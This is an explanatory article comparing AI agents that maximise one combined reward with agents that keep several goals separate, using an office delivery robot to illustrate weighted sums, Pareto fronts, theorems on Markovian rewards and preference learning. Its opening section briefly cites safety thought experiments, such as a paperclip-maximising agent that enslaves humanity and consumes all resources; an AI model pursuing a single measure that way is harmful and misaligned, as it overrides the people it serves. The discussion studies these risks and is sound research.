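# AI agents with several separate goals compared with agents that maximise one combined goal

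## What it means for an agent to have one goal or several

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Most agents in practical use have to serve several purposes. For example, the operator of a reservoir wants electricity from the dam, water for the farms downstream and no floods. The buyer of a delivery robot wants it to deliver parcels without damaging the furniture. A designer can deal with this in two broad ways. One is to combine the purposes into a single number and build an agent that maximises it. The other is to keep a separate score for each purpose and settle conflicts by some other rule, such as a priority order or a minimum for each score.

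Researchers in AI safety care about this choice because of two opposing fears. The first is that an agent will pursue a single measure at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. In the best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. David Silver and colleagues offered a hopeful example of an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and that might in time learn to quarry stone, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, saw the same danger in that example. The second fear is that an agent will have many goals whose conflicts nobody can predict. Humans are the obvious model for such an agent, but not an entirely reassuring one. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, observe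 that people pursue a shifting mix of goals and that nobody would want artificial agents to change theirs as unpredictably, though the paper does not reject human-like designs for that reason. Even Vamplew and colleagues, who favour separate goals, write that understanding an animal's internal machinery is not enough to predict its behaviour. An observer must also know the animal's present state and which of its needs that state makes most pressing.

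### Reward, return and policy

The usual theory of such agents is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. An office robot that carries parcels between rooms, for example, is in some state at each step (where it stands, what it carries, who is in the corridor) and takes an action, such as driving on or waiting. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, a number measuring how good the step was. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

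The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for a little less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. Since the agent cannot know what will happen, it uses the expected return, which is the average over the possible futures. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, so this kind of agent is a single-utility agent, meaning that its choices maximise the expected value of one number assigned to outcomes.

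All of this assumes a scalar reward, which is a single number that the agent receives as feedback at each step. Designers who care about several things usually produce that number by adding up a reward for each. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this might work for the reservoir. The engineers set a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power output and a negative reward whenever the farms run short of water. They train the agent, look at what it does, and change the numbers until they find the behaviour acceptable. Some researchers think that every goal amounts, in principle, to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals have to meet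 for the hypothesis to hold.

### Two scores and three plans

A vector reward is feedback in the form of a list, with one number for each goal. Suppose the owners of the office robot give it two scores from 0 to 10 each working day, one for deliveries and one for care for its surroundings, which covers door frames, furniture and people's feet. The robot has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Deliveries | Care for surroundings |
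|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Under plan A, the robot delivers everything and scrapes whatever is in its way. Under plan B, it drives slowly, completes less than half of its round and still occasionally scrapes something. Under plan C, it stays at its charger all day, so it does no harm but delivers nothing.

With a scalar reward, any two policies are either equally good or one is better. This is not always true when each goal has its own score. Plan A beats plan B on deliveries but loses to it on care, and the scores alone do not determine which is better overall. Hayes and colleagues say that vector values therefore give only a partial ordering of policies. Some options can still be ranked without deciding how important each goal is. An option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. A fourth plan that scored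 (3, 4) would be dominated by plan B, which does as well on care and better on deliveries. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto front, which includes plans A, B and C.

Dominance alone can't choose between these plans, so the robot needs a combination rule, which turns several scores into one choice. (If the rule produces a number, the literature calls it a utility function or scalarisation function.) The most common rule by far is the weighted sum. With a weight of 0.7 on deliveries and 0.3 on care, the plans score 7, 4 and 3, and the robot follows plan A. With the weights reversed, it follows plan C, and no pair of weights makes plan B the winner. The worst-score rule, which ranks options by their lowest score on any goal, gives 0, 4 and 0, so the robot follows plan B. A strict priority order with deliveries on top would pick plan A and use care only to break a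 tie.

When the robot applies the rule also matters. A weighted sum gives the same answer whether the robot combines its scores minute by minute or at the end of the day, which is why a problem with several goals and fixed weights reduces to an ordinary one with a scalar reward. With other rules, the timing can change the answer. Suppose the robot earns (4, 0) in the morning and (0, 4) in the afternoon. The worst-score rule gives 0 if the robot applies it to each half and adds the results, but 4 if the robot applies it to the day's total of (4, 4). Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) state in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a non-linear rule should be applied to the accumulated return, not to the reward at each step. A good policy may therefore need a memory. A robot that has neglected its surroundings all morning should perhaps behave differently in the afternoon from one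 that has not, even if both are in the same corridor with the same parcel.

A similar question arises if the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between plan A and plan C. Over many days it averages (5, 5), which dominates plan B, so plan B is on the Pareto front only if the robot has to stick to one plan or if people care about each day's result separately. Under the worst-score rule, the coin toss's score depends on whether the rule is applied before or after averaging. If the days are averaged first, the coin toss scores 5 and plan B scores 4. If each day is scored first, the coin toss gets 0, because every day it scores 0 on one of the goals. Hayes and colleagues give medical treatment as a case for scoring each outcome first, because a patient lives with one result and gets nothing from the average over other patients. For a problem more like a daily commute, people may only want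 a good balance over many trips.

### Where goals can be separate

Researchers call quite different systems "multi-objective", and asking only whether an agent "has" several goals causes much confusion. Goals can be separate in the feedback the agent receives, in the estimates it learns from that feedback, or in the rule it uses to choose actions. A system can keep goals separate at one of these stages and combine them at the next.

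**Feedback.** Collecting feedback separately can be useful in practice even if it is combined later. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps objects. Ordinary operators can judge whether it picked the object up, but only an expert can judge how stable the grip was or how the parts will wear, and a single pooled rating would dilute what the expert knows. In the LEMUR method, several teachers therefore compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and each teacher's answers alone are used to train a separate model of that teacher's preferences.

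The goals can also be barely separate at this point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, to reason. Fixed rules gave one score for a correct answer and another for the required format, and the training signal was the unweighted sum of the two. The designers had two goals and checked them separately, but the learning algorithm received only the total. If each score is worth one point, a correct answer in the wrong format earns the same total as a wrong answer in the correct format.

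**Estimates.** An agent that receives a vector reward can learn a separate value for each part of it, that is, a forecast of how much of each goal it will achieve. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to collect five fruits on a ten-by-ten grid, where fruit could lie in any of ten places. They split the reward into ten parts, one for each place, and gave each part its own learner. The agent added up the ten estimates for each move and took the move with the largest sum. The goals were therefore separate in the feedback and the estimates but combined in the choice. This suited the researchers' aim, which was to learn one task faster, and the agent did clearly better than a standard one that used the same network.

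Splitting the estimates can still change what an agent does. In one version of the fruit agent, each learner estimated the value of a move by assuming that the agent would afterwards pursue only that learner's fruit. The agent cannot head for every fruit at once, so the sum of these estimates does not correspond to any route it could take, and van Seijen and colleagues accept that the resulting policy is generally not the best one. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* by estimating every component for the policy the agent actually follows. The weighted sum of the components then equals the value of the whole.

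This lets engineers examine each component of the reward separately. In one test environment, an agent lands a spacecraft and receives separate rewards for things like touching down, staying upright and saving fuel. MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence as how much the agent's action would change without it. A component can make up a large share of the total reward and have almost no influence, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does. Learning is harder, however, because the agent must learn many forecasts instead of one. Their first version did markedly worse than the ordinary algorithm and needed two corrections to match it.

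*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simple and popular method in which the agent learns one value function for each goal and combines them only when it chooses an action. If it adds them, the goals merge at that step, but it could also apply a different rule to the same estimates. The office robot might discard every plan that scores below 3 on care, then take the remaining plan with the most deliveries. It would then follow plan B, which no weighted sum would select. For comparing designs, goals are separate in the choice when no fixed set of weights would reproduce what the agent picks.

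Even this can leave an agent in the single-utility class. A robot that rates each day by the lowest of that day's scores, and maximises the average of those ratings, is still maximising the expected value of one number. A strict priority order is a harder case, which Vamplew and colleagues cite in their 2021 paper as a preference that no scalar can represent.

An agent that is trained or selected on a single measure can also have several internal goals. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of evolution, which selects only for reproductive fitness but has produced animals that act on hunger, thirst, pain and attachment rather than on calculations about offspring. They allow that an artificial agent trained on a scalar reward might likewise develop its own internal signals, but they think it more practical to design the separate goals in from the start.

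In *LEMUR*, whether the agent has one goal or several depends on which part of the system one examines. The teachers are separate, and so are the models of their preferences, but each of the robot's policies learns from a weighted sum of those models' outputs, so the goals are merged within any one policy. The method trains a set of policies, each with its own weights, and the people concerned choose the one that suits them.

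## Adding goals into one number, and what is lost

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. For an option with scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights are never negative and usually add up to 1. Making them add up to 1 is only a convenience, because doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. How people should choose the weights is a separate problem. A weighted sum loses some things whatever the weights are.

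The office robot has two goals, so one weight fixes the other. With a weight of w on deliveries and 1 − w on care for its surroundings, the three plans score as follows:

- Plan A, with scores (10, 0): 10w
- Plan B, with scores (4, 4): 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- Plan C, with scores (0, 10): 10(1 − w)

If w is 0.5 or more, plan A scores at least 5. If w is 0.5 or less, plan C scores at least 5. Plan B always scores 4, so the robot never chooses it, even if the robot's owners think it is the only tolerable plan. As w rises past 0.5, the robot switches straight from sitting at its charger to scraping the furniture, so an engineer cannot find a compromise by adjusting the weights.

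If plan B scored (5, 5) instead, it would tie with the others at w = 0.5 and lose at every other weight. If it scored (6, 6), it would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can therefore select a compromise, but only if it gives up little enough on each goal.

### Options in a dent of the Pareto front

The general case is easiest to see on a graph with deliveries on the horizontal axis and care on the vertical one. A straight line from plan A to plan C passes through (5, 5), and plan B lies below it, closer to the origin. Points with the same weighted total also lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the total means moving that line outwards, at the same slope, as far as it can go while still touching an option. Whatever the slope, that option is A or C, because B sits in a dent between them. Mathematicians call a Pareto front with such a dent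 non-convex.

In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) consider robots that plan a path across a map, where each path has several costs. They state that weighted sums can find exactly those undominated paths that lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points on a graph of the paths' costs. In their example, a robot must balance keeping its path short against staying clear of obstacles. One reasonable path runs between the obstacles, but no choice of weights will make the planner return it, because its point on the graph lies in a dent, inside the hull's boundary.

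The alternative they study is the weighted maximum, which multiplies each cost by its weight and judges a path by the largest result. This is the worst-score rule with weights, applied to costs. For the office robot, if each cost is the shortfall from a perfect 10, the plans' costs are (0, 10) for A, (6, 6) for B and (10, 0) for C. With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted costs are 5, 3 and 5, so plan B wins. With suitable weights, the weighted maximum can reach every Pareto-optimal path.

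The weighted maximum is much harder to compute than the weighted sum. On a map made of discrete points, a planner can minimise a weighted sum in time that grows polynomially with the map's size. Minimising the weighted maximum is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that can do it in polynomial time for every map. An exact planner has to store all the undominated ways of reaching each point, and their number can grow exponentially. The search method that Kalavadia and colleagues propose is 10 to 100 times faster than earlier planners of this kind, with solutions of similar quality, but it is a heuristic and does not guarantee the best path.

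The paper also gives a limit on how much a planner can lose by minimising the weighted sum of the costs instead of the largest weighted cost, which is harder to minimise. With n goals and the same weights in both rules, the path with the smallest weighted sum has a largest weighted cost at most n times that of the best path. This is because a sum of n non-negative costs is at least as large as the largest of them and at most n times as large. For the office robot, the largest weighted costs of the two paths are 5 and 3, which is within the limit of a factor of 2. The loss comes close to the limit when the whole front is dented and the desired path lies in the middle, and changing the weights does not help in that case.

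Adding goals into one number loses little when the goals hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a method that evolves the software that turns a language model into an agent, optimising for two objectives. On one benchmark, only two candidates were undominated in the early generations. By the last generation, a single candidate was best on both objectives, so it would have ranked first under any positive weights.

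### Averaging before or after combining

Choosing between plans at random can fill in a dent. The daily coin toss between plans A and C averages (5, 5), and a biased coin gives any other point on the line between them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that when policies may include random choices, the achievable average returns form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy is then optimal for some set of weights. With deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, weighted sums may miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

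The robot's owners can lose something when the weighted sum passes over plan B, even though the coin toss beats plan B on both goals on average. An agent that maximises a weighted sum never has a reason to toss the coin. At equal weights the toss only ties with plans A and C, because all three total 5, and at any other weights A or C wins outright. The toss also never produces (5, 5) on a single day. Every day ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), so on half the days the robot scrapes the furniture and on the other half nobody gets a parcel.

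Whether the owners should mind depends on whether they average the days before combining the scores or combine the scores before averaging.

| Choice | Average result | Weighted sum, equal weights | Lowest score of the average | Average of each day's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A every day | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B every day | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan C every day | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
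| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A weighted sum gives the same result whether averaging or combining comes first, but the order reverses the worst-score rule's choice between plan B and the coin toss. Averaging first gives what researchers call the scalarised expected return, and combining first gives the expected scalarised return.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) found that averaging first was standard in the literature and called for more work on the other criterion. Part of the difficulty is technical. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. A weighted sum can be split up in this way, which is a large part of its appeal, but Hayes and colleagues point out that a non-linear rule cannot.

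### Whether one reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising a single scalar reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. Its main hypothesis is that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities would emerge in an agent that maximised one reward in a sufficiently rich environment. The paper distinguishes this from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent every goal.

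Silver and colleagues' best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It learned to balance attack against defence, and influence against territory, although nobody had told it how much each was worth. Many apparently separate goals are likewise means to a single end, and an agent that pursues that end can learn how much weight to give each of them. Silver and colleagues say much less about goals that are not means to one end. They write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

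In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation, and that it can represent a weighted combination of goals. They object that a linear combination leaves out options that lie in a dent in the trade-off curve, and that no scalar reward can represent a strict priority order. They consider Go a poor guide because it has one clearly defined objective, unlike most decisions outside board games. Even looking more closely at something means weighing the effort of gathering information against the consequences of a mistake, and they see no reason to assume that this trade-off is linear.

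The two groups also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues count multi-objective learning among the specialised problems. They argue that a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases, while a solution to a special case usually works only for that case. Vamplew and colleagues argue the opposite, because a scalar reward is a vector reward with only one entry. An agent built for vectors can therefore also handle scalars, but not the reverse. Sutton seems to have been blunter. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall him telling them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

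Vamplew and colleagues are right that nobody can recover the separate scores from their sum. But a single reward can express more than their reply acknowledges, because Silver and colleagues' definition of an environment lets the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. The office could record the robot's two scores separately, give no reward during the day, and give the lower of the two scores as the reward in the evening. The robot would then follow plan B, and its reward would still be a single scalar.

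Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider a construction of this kind for a rule with a threshold, and list its drawbacks. The agent learns slowly because it gets no feedback until the end. If outcomes depend partly on chance, it also has to observe the running scores, in which case it might as well use them directly. They acknowledge that the multi-objective approach generally needs more computation and that its algorithms have been studied far less.

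Their remaining, more fundamental objection is that an agent given a ready-made scalar can only follow the criterion that combines the scores first and averages afterwards. If each finished day has a fixed value, the coin toss between plan A and plan C is worth the average of the two, so it can never rank above both. But if averaging comes first, the worst-score rule ranks the coin toss above both plans, by 5 to 0. No scalar reward can reproduce that ranking, even one that takes the whole history into account.

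*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more broadly that anyone who relies on scalar rewards has already ruled out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. The paper asks researchers to be aware of this restriction and open to other ways of describing goals, but not to give up scalar rewards. Precup and Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021). That paper studies which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the agent's most recent experience, and finds some that no such reward can express.

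### Which rankings a single reward can reproduce

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify exactly which combination rules can be replaced by a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the present state and action. The evening payment to the robot would not qualify unless the state included the day's running scores. They start with k rewards, R₁ to Rₖ, and write Jᵢ(π) for the expected return of policy π on goal i. A combination rule uses these expected returns to rank all possible policies, so each return is averaged before the goals are combined. They ask whether some single reward, with the same states, actions and discount factor, gives exactly the same ranking.

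Their Theorem 1 is that if any single reward does, then a weighted sum does:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

A designer who has established that no weights will reproduce a rule can therefore stop looking for a cleverer Markovian reward.

The proof relies on expected returns being linear. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. If two policies tie on every goal, a rule based only on the goals must rank them equally, and so must the single reward. Skalse and Abate show that this is possible only if the single reward's expected return is a weighted sum of the expected returns on the goals.

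They then apply the theorem to four common rules.

| Combination rule | When a single Markovian reward can reproduce its ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict priority order | Only if all goals that the agent can affect rank policies identically or in exactly opposite ways |
| Worst-score rule | Only if the same goal has the lowest expected return under every policy |
| Counting how many goals reach their thresholds | Only if, for each goal, either every policy reaches the threshold or none does |
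| Floor on one goal, then maximise another | Only if the two goals rank policies identically, no policy gets above the floor, or every policy reaches it |

The exceptions are all cases in which the goals do not really compete or the rule has nothing to decide.

A floor shows the problem in numbers. Suppose that the robot must average at least 3 on care and should otherwise deliver as much as possible. If it follows plan A on 70% of days and plan C on 30%, it averages (7, 3). The rule ranks this mixture above plan C, which delivers nothing, and above plan A, which misses the floor. But a single reward always places a mixture somewhere between its ingredients. (As Bowling and colleagues show, constraints of this type also break two of the standard axioms of rational choice.)

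A strict priority of deliveries over care also cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, but for a different reason. Care needs a positive weight to break ties, yet it must never outweigh a difference in deliveries, however small. Random policies can make that difference arbitrarily small, so any positive weight on care will outweigh it in some cases.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result in social choice theory by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi considered a group of people who each maximise the expected value of a utility function. Suppose that the group also maximises the expected value of some utility function, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, the goals take the place of the members, and the single reward takes the place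 of the group's utility.

Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and applied the indifference condition to every possible lottery over them. But an agent may have infinitely many possible futures, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those futures. Skalse and Abate note that Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general under these looser conditions, so their theorem needed a separate proof.

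Both theorems assume that a single quantity determines the final choice, and weighted averaging follows from that assumption. They therefore don't prove that averaging is the right way to reconcile goals. Someone who finds the weighted sum's result for plan B unacceptable can take either theorem as a reason to reject the assumption.

### The best policy and the whole ranking

Skalse and Abate concede to the defenders of scalar reward that any deterministic, stationary policy is optimal under some scalar reward. Such a policy always takes the same action in the same state and does not change over time. The reward can be 0 for doing what the policy prescribes and −1 for anything else. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the same method with rewards of +1 and −1. If plan B is a policy of this kind, a single reward can therefore make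 the robot follow it. Silver and colleagues also mention that a suitably chosen reward can in principle produce any behaviour, but they do not base their argument on this because they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger.

The trick has limits. No Markovian reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A Markovian reward also cannot express the instruction "always go in the same direction" where either direction would do, because a reward that made both directions optimal would also make switching between them optimal. The more practical drawback is that the designer has to know the desired policy, action by action, before writing the reward.

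Skalse and Abate have another reason for requiring a reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies and not just the top place. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Suppose the robot's reward only counts how often it does what plan B prescribes. A policy that copies plan B almost perfectly but occasionally runs over someone's foot would earn more than one that takes different corridors and does the job just as well.

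This is a good reason to care about more than the optimum, though requiring an exact match over all policies is very demanding. Training compares only some of them, and a reward that ranks a few unlikely pairs wrongly might do little harm. The theorem establishes that an exact match is impossible for most rules, but Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose, at worst, if its designers approximate such a rule with a scalar reward. The factor of n that Kalavadia and colleagues derived answers this for one simple kind of planning problem.

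### What learning agents find in practice

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), compared rules for combining goals in two small simulated worlds. In the first, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure while trying to take as few steps as possible, and more distant treasures are worth more. The version they used has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and the Pareto front is concave along its whole length.

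They trained MO Q-Learning with a weighted sum and with the Chebyshev rule, which tries to minimise the largest weighted shortfall of any goal from its ideal value. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 settings, and trained the agent for 400,000 steps. For comparison, they ran Pareto Q-Learning, which uses no weights and learns a set of undominated policies at once. They averaged all results over ten trials with different random seeds.

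| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-Learning | 9 | 801.82 |

As the geometry predicts, the weighted sum's 11 settings led to only two of the ten trade-offs, one at each end of the front. Hypervolume, a common measure of success in this field, barely reflects the eight that were missing. It measures the region of outcomes that the solutions dominate, starting from a poor reference point. Here the reference point was so poor that the two extreme solutions already covered 97% of the achievable total.

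The Chebyshev rule can in principle reach into a dent, so its poor result needs a different explanation. Shah and Jeewa observed that with both rules the agent often found solutions during training and then lost them. They suspect that the rules favour certain regions, and they note that the Chebyshev version is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal solution. The difficulty of using non-linear rules with the Bellman equation may also contribute, though the experiment did not test this. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several non-linear rules that could in theory recover dented regions also failed in training with PPO, a more modern algorithm. In one case, a change that should have helped made the learning signal too noisy for the algorithm to control.

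In the second world, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal. The three objectives required 64 weight settings, and the true front is unknown. Here the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. It also found more solutions, although the paper's counts are inconsistent, at 14 against 11 in the discussion and 12 against 9 in the results table. Shah and Jeewa suggest that this front is probably not dented everywhere, which would let a weighted sum find more of it. They could not run Pareto Q-Learning because it stores values for every combination of state and action, and Four-Room has too many.

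## Where the weights come from

The owners of the office robot can set the weights themselves, or a learning algorithm can infer them from the owners' choices. Either way, a weight's effect depends on the scale of the score it multiplies.

With weights of 0.7 on deliveries and 0.3 on care, the robot follows plan A. Suppose someone scores care out of 100 instead of 10. The plans stay the same, but their totals change from 7, 4 and 3 to 7, 14.8 and 30, and the robot stays at its charger. Multiplying every care score by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight on care by ten, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the owners have fixed both scales.

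### Putting scores on a common scale

A common remedy is to normalise the scores, which means rescaling each goal's scores by how much the options differ on that goal. Range normalisation divides each score by the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the goal. Variance normalisation divides it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The two methods can select different plans, even though both seem neutral. Suppose the owners replace plan B with two new plans, D and E, keep A and C, and give the goals equal weights after normalising.

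| Plan | Deliveries | Care | Total after dividing by range | Total after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 1.10 | 2.58 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.37 |

Both goals have a range of 10, so range normalisation gives a point of deliveries the same weight as a point of care, and plan D scores highest. The standard deviation is larger for care (4.56) than for deliveries (3.64) because the care scores cluster at the two ends of the scale. Dividing each goal's scores by their standard deviation therefore makes a point of deliveries worth about 25% more than a point of care, and plan A scores highest.

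Plan E affects this result even though nobody would choose it, since plan A dominates it. If the owners delete plan E, the two standard deviations become nearly equal and plan D wins under variance normalisation too. Range normalisation has a similar weakness when an option is extreme. If the list included a destructive plan that scored −10 on care, the range for care would double and plan A would beat plan D.

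Designers can avoid this by choosing reference points that do not depend on the list of options. Adikari and colleagues do so in some of their results for LEMUR, the method that trains a separate model of each teacher's preferences. They set 0 at the return of a random policy and 1 at the return of an agent trained on the true rewards. They use this scale only to compare results, but a designer could use a similar one to set weights. Equal weights would then mean that going from random to expert behaviour is worth the same on every goal, which is itself a judgement about how much the goals matter.

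### Inferring weights from comparisons

People who cannot name a weight may still know which of two results they prefer. Suppose the owners prefer a day that scores (6, 3) to one that scores (4, 6). If they are using a weighted sum with weight w on deliveries, then

6w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 6(1 − w), so w > 0.6.

They also prefer (3, 7) to (6, 2), which gives

3w + 7(1 − w) > 6w + 2(1 − w), so w < 0.625.

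Two answers have narrowed the weight to between 0.6 and 0.625, and a third could narrow it further. The learner can now predict choices that the owners have never made. At w = 0.61, plans A, B and C total 6.1, 4 and 3.9, so the robot follows plan A and scrapes the furniture. The owners compared only moderate results and may not have intended this. The prediction depends on the assumption that they apply one fixed weight everywhere.

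Some preferences can't be represented by any set of weights. Suppose plan A scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, plan B scores 4 on both, and plan C scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. If the first goal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the combined scores are 10w for A, 4 for B and 10(1 − w) for C. If the owners prefer B to A, then 4 > 10w, so w must be below 0.4. If they also prefer B to C, then 4 > 10(1 − w), so w must be above 0.6. No w meets both conditions. The owners' preferences are still consistent, but B lies where the Pareto front curves inward, and no weighted sum ranks such a plan first.

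Practical learners rarely notice such a contradiction, because they allow for mistakes. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers x to y depends on the difference between the totals:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S(x) − S(y))))

The number k describes how consistently the person follows the totals. Suppose the owners choose plan B every time, equally often against A and against C. The best-fitting weight is then 0.5, which puts plan B one point behind each rival. With k = 1, the model gives plan B only a 27% chance of being chosen in each comparison. Lowering k improves the fit, and the best fit is k = 0, which treats the owners' perfectly consistent answers as coin tosses.

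### Learning trade-offs from feedback

LEMUR fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each teacher's answers. In most of the tests, the teachers were programs that answered according to a hidden weighting of the true rewards. For a simulated running robot, one teacher gave speed a weight of 0.6 and saving energy a weight of 0.4, and the other teacher reversed these weights. The algorithm trained six policies, each with its own weights on the two teachers.

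Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with PbMORL, which pools all the teachers' answers in one model. On a simulated one-legged hopper, LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million and PbMORL's was 2.27 million. In the other three environments, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other. On the running robot, the researchers also scored each method's best compromise, counting the worse-off teacher twice as much as the other. LEMUR scored 4,886 and PbMORL scored 3,313. LEMUR also kept over 90% of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards when the researchers set the teachers' weights as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1. In the only test with human teachers, two of the researchers answered 200 questions each, which took each of them under half an hour.

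A single agent trained on the average of the teachers' learned rewards made little progress, which the researchers take as evidence against merging conflicting feedback. But the comparison does not show that merging was the cause, because each LEMUR policy also maximises a weighted sum of the learned rewards. With equal weights, its objective would be the same as the single agent's. LEMUR's six policies also learn from a shared store of experience, and removing that store reduced performance more than removing any other component tested. Each teacher's score was the best return from any of the six policies, so the two teachers' scores could come from different policies.

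In LEMUR, people choose how much each teacher should count, and the system does not learn this. In the standard version, each question also comes with a trade-off between the underlying rewards, which the learner knows. A version without this information still learned reasonable compromises, though its returns were somewhat lower and more variable.

A harder problem is to recover several goals from one person who states no weights and judges everything at once. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let this person give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each answer a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. With two goals and the settings from their own test, where d₁ and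 d₂ are the first option's leads on each goal, the scores are:

- First is better: (d₁ + d₂)/2
- Second is better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2
- Equally good: 1
- Incomparable: about 0.35 × |d₁ − d₂|

Plan A leads plan B by 6 on deliveries and trails it by 4 on care, so the scores are 1, −1, 1 and 3.54. The model predicts "incomparable" 86% of the time. If plan A instead scored (8, 8), it would lead plan B by 4 on both goals, and the model would predict a clear preference for it 94% of the time. An "incomparable" answer is therefore useful because it shows where the goals conflict, but many existing methods discard such answers.

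Allowing "incomparable" as a fourth answer makes learning harder. If a loss is convex, a learner that keeps reducing it cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable model with this fourth answer has a convex loss when there are two or more goals. Roughly, this is because "incomparable" must be likely when one option is far ahead on deliveries and far behind on care, whichever option that is, but less likely in between, where the options are equal.

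They also prove that under their model, even unlimited data may not reveal the separate goals. With two goals, the answers reveal everything about them except which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals produce the same answers. The answers always identify the sum of the goals, but only because the model assumes that clear preferences depend on an unweighted sum. That assumption settles the problem of units before learning starts.

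The researchers illustrated this on a five-by-five grid with 5,000 comparisons by a simulated expert that followed their model. They gave the learner the number of goals in advance. With two goals, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learner recovered both well. When they added a third goal, staying away from obstacles, the learner wrongly assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other two. It also gave the top-row goal a reward at the target cell, which is in the bottom row.

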